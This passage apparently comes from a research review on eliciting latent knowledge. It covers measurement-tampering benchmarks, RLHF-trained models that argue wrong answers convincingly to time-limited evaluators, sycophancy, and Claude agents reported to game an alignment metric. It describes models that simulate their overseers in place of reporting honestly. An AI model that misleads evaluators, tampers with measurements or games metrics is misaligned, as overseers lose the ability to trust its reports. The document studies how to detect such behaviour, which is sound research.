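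The labeler therefore has good reason to answer "safe" whenever the picture looks normal. That answer is wrong only when a thief has looped the camera, which happens in 5% of all scenes. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in those scenes.

If a reporter trains on 1,000 scenes in these proportions, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 950, so this learnable error favors the simulator. If the experimenter removes the 50 looped scenes, both reporters match all 950 remaining labels, and the labels no longer favor either. The program can then generate thousands of looped scenes for testing the trained reporter, so their rarity doesn't limit the test. The owner of a real vault couldn't remove the looped scenes this way, because the owner has no answer key.

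The tie also depends on yes/no labels. If labelers give probabilities instead, they will put the chance that the diamond is safe at 95% whenever the picture is normal, while a translator that has read a clean log will put it near 100%. Training on the 95% labels then favors the simulator in all 900 safe scenes, even after the looped scenes are removed. The experimenter can restore the tie by telling the labelers that no looped scenes remain, because a normal picture then guarantees that the diamond is safe.

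### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to build such gaps for language models. It describes four datasets, each with a hidden outcome and several yes/no measurements of it. The measurements stand in for the labelers. An overseer who trusted them would call the outcome good whenever all of them were positive.

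Each scene in the vault dataset is a short Python program. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then check the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code has already ensured that the shine and description measurements will be positive. All three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone, so the scene is a fake positive. If the diamond were still there, it would be a real positive.

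| Dataset | Hidden outcome | Measurements | How well the predictor predicts single measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | An AI meets its profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in transaction records | 0.92 |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten text should have if it does | 0.84 |
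| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of its test cases | 0.77 |

The last column gives AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Only the vault is fully a generated world, because running its code determines every fact. For the stories, GPT-4 generated the text, the measurements and the answer key, so a reporter's answer may be marked wrong only because it differs from GPT-4's.

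Every dataset contains trusted examples, whose measurements always match the outcome, and untrusted ones, whose measurements may not. In the vault dataset, 29 easy action templates produce 5,000 trusted scenes. Adding 76 harder templates produces 20,000 untrusted scenes, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. A method may train on the measurements from all scenes, but it has no access to the true outcomes of the untrusted ones.

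Roger and colleagues score each method by how well it ranks real positives above fake ones, again as an AUROC. A perfect simulator of the measurements gives every positive example the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as that of a reporter that guesses. Accuracy on the disagreement set therefore distinguishes simulation from guessing better than this metric does.

The most direct test of whether honesty generalizes is to fine-tune a model on the trusted examples and apply it to the untrusted ones, but this did not work well. In the vault, several other methods did much better. In the stories, simple baselines like this one either failed to separate real from fake positives or tended to rank the fakes higher.

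The better methods start with a predictor trained on all the measurements and attach a probe to it. One method, probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed attempts at tampering. If a robber leaves a hard rock but forgets the printed description, the measurements contradict each other. The probe learns to tell such scenes from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also detect tampering that succeeds completely. Another method trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes are more anomalous for the predictor than real positives are. A third erases the direction in the activations that encodes whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted scenes using what remains of the activations.

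The evidence probe did best in the vault and the stories. On text properties it beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true outcomes, and on function correctness nothing beat the baselines. In these last two datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. For example, a program can pass one test and fail another because of an ordinary bug.

Later in 2023, the same researchers argued in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than learning from weak labels in general. If so, success in the vault is limited evidence about knowledge gaps where there are no clumsy tampering attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering by hand, so no AI was searching for tricks that the probes would miss.

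In one variant, Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence probe stopped working, probably because it had learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence, not whether tampering had occurred. Detecting what the overseer would find is very close to human simulation. Training the whole model, rather than just a probe, to predict such evidence worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

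Another variant is relevant to the worry about pretraining. Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and other familiar words in the vault programs with random letters. The predictor's scores on the measurements fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the methods separated real from fake positives about as well as before, so the models relied mostly on patterns in the vault data rather than on what they had learned about Python in pretraining.

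*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the vault and the stories again. The ACE method trains two classifiers to fit the trusted examples and to disagree confidently about some of the untrusted ones. One may then learn to predict the true outcome and the other the measurements. Tampering in these datasets only ever makes a bad outcome look good, so researchers can choose the classifier that predicts "bad" where the two disagree, without consulting the answer key.

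ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe in the vault and clearly beat the baselines on the stories, without using any measurements from untrusted examples. However, it needs an assumption about how often the classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10%, which is about the true share of fake positives. In the small vault world, where thieves loop the camera in only 5% of scenes, the same setting would force the classifiers to disagree on as many ordinary scenes as looped ones.

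The evidence probe originally scored 0.95 in the vault and 0.86 on the stories, and it scored 0.985 and 0.961 in these experiments. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the predictors differed slightly because of their random starting weights and the order of the training data, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores. If chance can move a score by 0.1, experimenters should train several predictors before drawing conclusions about a reporter.

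### Whether the predictor knows the outcome

Mallen and colleagues object that Roger and colleagues never trained knowledge of the true outcomes into their models. The models learned to predict measurements, which may not have required learning to infer the outcomes, so a reporter may fail only because its predictor contains no knowledge of the outcome.

Roger and colleagues tried to choose tasks in which working out the outcome is a natural step toward predicting the measurements. To predict what a program will print, for instance, a model probably has to keep track of what is in the list. But they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this. They also describe how a model could predict one test result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without working out whether the function as a whole is correct.

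Their best evidence is that a probe trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect on the stories, so the predictor's activations contained enough information to tell real positives from fake ones. This doesn't prove that the predictor had computed the distinction itself, because the probe might have combined clues that the predictor kept separate. But a linear probe can only add up weighted clues, which limits how much it could compute on its own. On function correctness, even models trained on the true outcomes did badly, so Mallen and colleagues' objection fully applies there.

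An experimenter can also design a world so that the predictions themselves reveal what the predictor knows. In the small vault world, a predictor that only has to predict the picture needs to know that a looped camera will show a normal one, but has no need to know where the diamond is. Suppose the program adds a scale under the pedestal, which the labelers can't see and the predictor must also predict. A predictor that used only the picture would be unsure of the scale's reading whenever the picture looked normal. Its average error, measured as log loss, could not fall below

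$$0.95\times H\!\left(\tfrac{0.05}{0.95}\right)\approx 0.28\ \text{bits per scene},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the predictor's error on new scenes is well below 0.28 bits, the predictor must be using the network log to infer thefts. The experimenter can check this before training any reporter.

### Decoding hidden states

Other researchers have trained models on generated worlds and looked inside them for variables that the models never observed. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and strings of letters produced by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a letter at each move. An ideal observer sees only the letters, but can keep a probability for each state and update it after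 every letter $x$:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $x$. The denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one. A labeler in the vault example does the same kind of calculation when a normal picture raises their estimate of the chance that the diamond is safe from 90% to 95%.

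One of the processes has three hidden states, and the ideal observer's possible beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activation values to the observer's probabilities for the three states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

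Another process allows 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next letter. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) but matched distances between next-letter predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). So a predictor can infer a variable it is never shown, and can retain more about it than the next prediction requires. But this information was spread over several layers and not fully available in the last one, so a reporter attached only to the last layer could miss it.

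These processes have only a few states. Poker is a richer test because each player's cards are hidden from the others. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on more than two million computer-generated hands. A small nonlinear probe could read the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 98% accuracy, while a linear probe managed about 80%. The rank follows directly from cards in the record, so determining it does not require inferring anything unseen.

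To test inference, Kamel and colleagues masked every private card except one player's and trained a probe to estimate that player's chance of winning. Its estimates correlated at 0.59 with chances computed by simulation, accounting for about a third of the variation. Both results were strongest in the earliest layers, where the network has done little processing, so the nonlinear probe may have done much of the calculation itself.

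A model may not use a variable even if a probe can read it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset to report the force of gravity on a planet. Its answers were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the data it was given. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that forces did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, so more data alone may not help. As Kepler showed, the shape of an orbit is enough to predict where a planet will go, without calculating forces.

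Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. A researcher fine-tunes the model on many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the hidden state. If the model has learned that state, it should tend to give the same answer to inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs that don't. For the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the full board.

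An ordinary probe can't settle this, because several versions of the state may be readable from the same activations. This test is closer to a reporter's situation, since a reporter also has to extend a limited set of labels to new cases. In the vault, a reporter might rely on whatever shortcut the predictor uses for the picture and the scale, even if a probe could find the diamond.

### Whose terms, and at what cost

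Experimenters write synthetic worlds in human concepts, but the predictor may use different ones. The vault program stores the diamond's presence as a single fact, and the experimenter checks reporters against that fact. The predictor might instead track something that coincides with the diamond's presence in every scene it has seen, as the Othello models tracked legal moves. A reporter that faithfully translated this substitute would be wrong whenever it differed from the diamond's presence, and the experimenter could not tell from the stored fact whether the reporter was simulating the labelers or translating a different concept.

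Success in a generated world is also limited evidence that a method will succeed on harder translations. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which a model's concepts are not higher- or lower-level versions of human ones. Such a mismatch is unlikely to arise in a world that people programmed from human concepts such as diamonds, thieves and cameras.

Another problem is that the labelers in these datasets are easy to simulate. In the small vault, a human simulator only has to check whether the picture looks normal. In the tampering datasets, it only has to predict whether every measurement is positive, which the predictor was already trained to do. Roger and colleagues note that the predictor's activations are certain to contain a direction for this. A reporter can copy that signal with almost no extra computation, whereas simulating a person takes a lot.

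Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing computation to favor honesty. To answer even one question, a simulator of a person may have to reconstruct everything the person would conclude about the scene, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. They found two ways the penalty could fail. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer could take a lot of computation, and the training questions might be easy enough that simulating a person takes little. They left open whether a dataset with hard enough questions would make the penalty favor honesty.

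Another penalty, for reporters that rely on conclusions the predictor reaches late, can backfire in a vault like this one. The thief loops the camera before taking the diamond, so a predictor that works through events in order can compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues use a similar burglary to show that rewarding early answers could favor the simulator.

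A labeler written as one line of code is much easier to simulate than a person, so a reporter that learns to simulate it might have learned to translate what the predictor knows if people had supplied the labels. But a small world also makes translation easier, so a reporter that is honest there might not be honest with a larger predictor.

Generated worlds let an experimenter vary how hard it is to imitate the labelers separately from how hard it is to report honestly. One set of labelers could look at a single camera, while another weighed readings from 20 unreliable sensors and remembered which had failed before. The experimenter could train only on scenes in which both sets were right, so that the labels were identical, and test on scenes in which both were wrong. Identical labels could not change how often training produced honest reporters, so something else in the training set would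 have to lead the reporter to imitate one set of labelers and not the other. Questions about what the labelers believe, mixed in with questions about the diamond, would do this.

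## Labelers made weak on purpose

An experimenter can take a labeler who could have answered well and withhold something the labeler needs, instead of using a written rule as the labeler. Someone who has what was withheld supplies the answer key, as in sandwiching.

| What the labeler lacks | Source of the answer key | What the errors may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People with no time limit | Whatever looks right at a glance |
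| Part of the input | People who see all of it | Whatever the visible part suggests |
| Expertise | Experts | Common misconceptions |
| Size (a small model labels) | Correct answers supplied with the dataset | Whatever the small model failed to learn |

Limits on time and input are easy to adjust. Giving labelers ten minutes instead of three narrows the knowledge gap without changing the questions. But a labeler who runs out of time may guess, and random errors can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

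People under strain seem to make some systematic errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers reported an overwhelming mental load and relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all cues that a model could learn.

### Evaluators with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to score well with a reward model. The researchers measured how often people with limited time accepted wrong answers.

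In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. One version of the training used a reward model trained on general chat preferences, and another used a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments.

In the other task, a 7B coding model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. A pilot study found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This rule had a 0.59 correlation with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

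The time-limited evaluators took no part in the training. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions, written before and after training, without knowing which model had written which answer. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

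| | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. To keep the comparison fair, the last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model's training, so the result isn't due to a few easily fooled people. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

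Before the model was trained, readers choosing between two answers were wrong about 42% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time. Guessing would be wrong only about half the time, so the model's arguments must have been misleading them.

This makes such people harder to use as labelers. When they judge a model's arguments, their errors depend on what the model writes, so a disagreement set measured before training will be out of date afterwards. An experimenter can avoid this by collecting the labels in advance from people who see only the questions.

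### When the model can't see the answer either

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the model had rarely received enough of the passage to answer the question. The software cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

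They then gave both models the full text, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original's had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy rose little above chance. They reran only this setup and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how many of the corrected model's remaining errors would have fooled the readers.

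In a reply included in the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also note that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning. Withholding the passage is a fair way to imitate a labeler with limited input. But a test of honesty also needs a model that knows the answer, and a model that has read a tenth of a story doesn't have one to report. Its convincing arguments were bluffs, so they don't show what it would have said if it had known the answer.

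The programming task has a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. Before training, its wrong programs usually failed the first test that evaluators wrote. After training, they passed all three to five, although the model had never seen those tests. The model may have learned to predict what its labelers will check, but a reward for passing simple tests would also be expected to produce this result, because a program that handles simple inputs will pass most simple tests whoever writes them.

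Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to insert flaws on purpose, but on these programs it did little better than chance. The probe may have been too weak, or the model may not have known that its programs were wrong. The experiment had no separate check on what the model knew.

### A small model in the labeler's place

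Human studies are slow, and this one took 150 hours of evaluation. Replacing the human labeler with a small model makes the experiment fast enough to repeat across many tasks. Burns and colleagues set out the standard procedure in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label questions it had not seen, and fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They then scored the student on held-out questions with known answers.

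"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude, training stronger "students" on labels from weaker "teachers". The students nearly always beat their teachers, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. The paper also measured how much of the gap they recovered between the teacher's performance and that of the same student model trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of this gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually about 10%.

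The students also copied their teachers' errors, and did so more as training went on. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the labels. An extra term in the training loss reduced the copying by rewarding the student for keeping confident predictions that contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It failed in most cases when the prompt contained the teacher's verdict, with an average recovery of only about 5%.

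A student's activations can also hold information that its outputs don't show. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct answers reached 72% accuracy on the original large model. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new probe of the same kind reached 78%, close to the 82% of a model fine-tuned on correct answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, but the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's.

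Recovery figures have since risen sharply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days improving on earlier methods with a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then recovered 97% after five more days. Anthropic adds that the agents also gamed the metric in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains did not carry over to production.

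### Learning when to trust the teacher

Another way to raise the student's accuracy is to throw away the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate whether a weak teacher's answer is correct. The network's input is the teacher's activations at the last token of the answer. It is trained on a dataset with known answers, then used to score the teacher's labels on a different dataset. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

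In one test, the teacher was OLMo 2 1B, an open model that averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The student was the 13B version.

| Training of the 13B student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The first row shows that a student can beat its teacher without learning from the teacher's labels, since this student was 30 points ahead before it had seen any. With the teacher's 43.1% as the floor, the performance gap recovered is 83% for random weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student as the floor instead, which gives 12% for the same labels and 96% for the trusted ones.

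Training on filtered labels can even work better than training on ground-truth labels. Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of chess puzzles at the end of a chain in which each trained student taught the next, compared with 40.0% after training on the official solutions. This is partly because the official solution was not always the best move. When the trust function accepted a move that the dataset marked wrong, a chess engine often rated that move above the official one.

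For a test of honesty, filtering moves the two kinds of reporter closer to a tie without favoring the honest one, as removing the looped-camera scenes did in the small vault world. In the multiple-choice experiments, 2% of the retained labels were still wrong, but on hard mathematics problems 31% were. These errors may not be random, because the wrong labels that get through are the ones the trust function is least able to distinguish from right ones.

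The method also needs correct answers to some questions in the same format, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. People overseeing a system that knows more than they do could supply correct answers only to the easier questions. They would have to hope that the teacher's signs of error look the same on the harder ones.

### Gains without hidden knowledge

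In weak-to-strong generalization, a student can outperform its teacher by failing to reproduce errors that follow no pattern it can learn. This requires no hidden knowledge, so the student's better answers don't by themselves show that it is honestly reporting something its teacher didn't know.

The experiments on trust functions include two cases in which student and teacher were the same model. OLMo 2 1B, trained on a random selection of its own labels, rose from 43.1% to 49.0%, and Qwen3-0.6B rose from 52.6% to 59.2%. These gains can't come from a knowledge gap, since there was none between student and teacher, but some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

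Simpler networks show the same effect. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks with random, fixed internal features, where a model is "strong" only because it has more features. Such a student has not been trained on text and has no beliefs to report. Yet in one setting its error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth.

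For linear students, the mathematics is short. Let $f$ be the true answers, viewed as a function of the question, and let the teacher's labels be $f+e$, where $e$ is its error. Let $P$ be the projection onto the functions that the student can represent, and suppose that $f$ is one of them. With enough labels, the student learns $P(f+e)=f+Pe$, so

$$\underbrace{\lVert e\rVert^2}_{\text{teacher's error}}=\underbrace{\lVert Pe\rVert^2}_{\text{student inherits}}+\underbrace{\lVert (I-P)e\rVert^2}_{\text{student filters out}}$$

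Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, credit this account to earlier theorists and further conclude that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be, because the same total error can divide between the two parts in any proportion. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

The equation also gives a reason to expect larger models to do worse, because a student that can represent more functions can represent more of its teacher's mistakes. A language model trained on human writing probably represents human misconceptions very well, so $P$ would not remove them.

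Filtering can remove more than random noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularization and early stopping among the advantages that earlier theories give the student. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can improve on its teacher even when most of the teacher's error is bias, the error that would remain after averaging many teachers trained on different samples. But according to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student copies its teacher's precision on the concepts it learns from the labels, and a teacher that lacks a concept can make the student discard information it could have used.

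Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing labeler errors that the student could reproduce with random errors. They trained linear probes on a language model's activations on science questions. The weak labelers were probes that used only some of the features, while the student used all of them and could therefore reproduce any labeler exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than these labelers. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to match the weak labelers' accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

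The third version combined the two by adding random errors to labels from a probe with 300 features. The student was more accurate than the noisy labels, but only about as accurate as the probe. It had learned to simulate the probe without the added errors. An experimenter who saw only the improvement over the labels might have wrongly concluded that the student was reporting honestly.

### Scoring the errors a model could predict

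The control is to score the student separately on the questions where a model could have predicted the labelers' errors, since a human simulator gets all of these questions wrong.

When the labelers are small models, an error counts as predictable if a model like the student can predict it. Asking several labelers the same question, as one might with people, doesn't quite identify these errors, because several small models may share an error that the student's training still filters out, as the result on bias shows.

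The experimenter can set aside some questions with their answers and train another copy of the student to predict when the labeler will be wrong. This error predictor can see the correct answers because it only models the labeler's mistakes and never serves as the reporter. The experimenter then runs it on new questions and selects the labeler errors that it gave a probability above one half. The student's score on these questions should be compared with the score of the copy trained on correct answers.

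Trust functions are similar to such an error predictor. They ranked correct labels above wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.92, so a weak teacher's errors can be quite predictable. But trust functions use the teacher's activations, which the student does not have access to. Errors that can be predicted only from those activations are noise to the student.

The set of predictable errors may be small. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not easily fit the errors of smaller ones, which would help explain why their largest students copied the fewest. If the set is small, the experiment could hardly tell honest reporters from simulators, however high the recovery. The experimenter can then collect more labels, so that fainter patterns become learnable, or give the labeler errors with a known pattern. Scoring the student at several points in training also helps, because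 copying tends to start late.

### Training across levels of oversight

In Evaluation-Conditioned Training, Harris and colleagues use training prompts that each describe the evaluator who will judge the answer. The evaluators vary in quality, and at deployment the prompt describes a better one than any in training. A simulator that tries to satisfy a perfectly informed evaluator would have to answer from its own knowledge.

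In their first experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political answers with four degrees of progressive or conservative slant, each with a matching description. When the prompt then described an unbiased evaluator, another model judged 64.8% of paired answers even-handed. The figure was 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with randomly shuffled ones. The original model scored 82.0% with the same unbiased instruction, so the method recovered some of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training.

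The second experiment is closer to a test of honesty. Qwen2.5 7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The prompt gave $s$ as a percentage of its maximum. Since $s$ averages 1, a model that can't see the percentage earns as much on average by always agreeing as by being honest.

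At deployment, the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as 0%, lower than any value in training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the percentages and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled percentages. In six of nine runs the model learned to respond strongly to the percentage, and in the other three it kept flattering the user.

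Deployment differed less from training than it appears to. Whenever $s$ was below 1 (a percentage below 67), the honest answer already earned the highest reward. Training had therefore rewarded honesty with about half of the simulated evaluators, and the model only had to continue the trend. In a real knowledge gap, however, no available evaluator rewards the true answer to the questions that matter.

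Harris and colleagues raise a related objection themselves. A model might assume that a description of an evaluator refers to one its developers could really employ, and so discount a description that is implausibly good. If asked to satisfy a perfect evaluator, it would then give the answer that the best evaluator it considers realistic would give. Harris and colleagues expect models to take the description at face value to some extent, but are unsure.

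Time-limited labelers would allow a harder test. The model could be trained on labels from labelers given one, three or ten minutes, with each prompt stating the limit. At test time the prompt would describe a labeler with no limit, and the experimenter would score only questions that every timed group got wrong in a predictable way. The model could not answer these correctly by copying the best evaluator in the training data.

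### Whether small models err like people

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Language models may imitate people easily because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, but nothing in pretraining teaches them to imitate a smaller model. If a small model's errors are harder to copy than a person's, students trained on a small model's labels will look more honest than students trained on a person's.

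Evidence from models that grade other models' work suggests that their errors do differ from people's. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decision tasks, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated strongly with people's, but it overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared model judges with human annotators and found that the direction of a judge's errors depended on the model and its prompt. Adding a policy document made the stronger judge stricter but no better at telling good work from bad, and it didn't change the weaker one. A small model is therefore only one possible labeler, and its errors may not match even those of a slightly larger model.

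The small models in weak-to-strong experiments also label questions without anyone trying to persuade them. People who oversee a stronger system will often read its explanations. The readers who had three minutes accepted many more wrong answers after training improved the arguments.

An experimenter could test whether a small model is a good substitute for hurried people by giving the same questions to both, with the model matched to the people's accuracy. One copy of a student would be trained on each set of labels, and the experimenter would compare how many predictable errors each copy repeats. If the copies differed, the small model would be a poor substitute for those people. If they didn't, the result would cover only questions that unhurried people can answer, because the experiment needs an answer key. People may make other kinds of mistakes about a system that no one understands,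 and this comparison can't sample those.

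## Labelers who are wrong in a systematic way

When a small model supplies the labels, the experimenter has to work out which of its errors a student could have predicted. If the experimenter instead generates the errors from a rule, they know this in advance. For example, labelers might accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so they would accept 25 + 31 = 66 and reject 25 + 31 = 56.

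This rule determines which wrong answers a human simulator will give. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic wouldn't be expected to accept 66 more often than 46 or 57, but a simulator always accepts 66 and rejects 56. The experimenter can also compute the labelers' answer for any new sum and generate as many disagreements as the test needs. Because the labelers' mistakes are learnable, Theorem 5.1 predicts that a perfectly capable model trained on these labels would copy them.

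### Alice, Bob and 12 false rules

Mallen and colleagues used rules of this kind to train "quirky" language models, in work released in 2023 and revised in 2024. They assembled 12 datasets of two-choice questions and gave each question two labels, one correct and one that follows a false rule.

| Dataset | Question | False rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the largest city in the region? |
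| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude east of Greenwich? |
| Population | Do more than 30,000 people live in this city? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Science | Is this answer to a science question right? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? |
| Reviews | Is this product review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
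| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a word such as "not" or "never"? |
| Authors | Did this author write this book? | Is the author's first name right? |
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | Is this result right? | Is it the true result with the first digit one too high? |

Most of the rules imitate mistakes a person might make. Someone who assumes the largest city is always the capital will be right about Colorado, whose capital is Denver, and wrong about New York State, whose capital is Albany. Bob, the character who follows the false rules, therefore answers some questions correctly and gets others predictably wrong.

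Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models. They trained the models to give the correct label when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the false rule's label when it contained "Bob", though on a few datasets the models barely learned the false rule. Bob represents the labelers, since a model that has learned his rule reproduces his mistakes regardless of what it knows.

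In this arrangement, the experimenter can easily check whether the model knows an answer by asking the same question with Alice's name in the prompt. If the model gets it right for Alice and wrong for Bob, ignorance can't explain the error.

### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

The reporter in these experiments is a linear probe. The main test asks whether a probe that learned from easy questions with truthful answers can find the truth on hard questions while the model is giving Bob's answers:

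1. Sort each dataset by difficulty. For sums, Mallen and colleagues used the size of the smaller number. For cities, they used population, since models know less about small places. The easiest quarter of the questions count as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.
2. Give the model easy questions with Alice's name and record its activations at one layer. Train the probe to predict the correct labels from them.
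3. Give the model hard questions with Bob's name and apply the probe without further training.
4. Compare the probe's output with the correct answers.

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so the training labels fit both a probe that reads the model's knowledge and one that reads its upcoming output. Training labels also fit both the direct translator and the human simulator, where the labelers' beliefs take the place of the model's output. In Bob's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output can differ, which makes it possible to tell the two probes apart.

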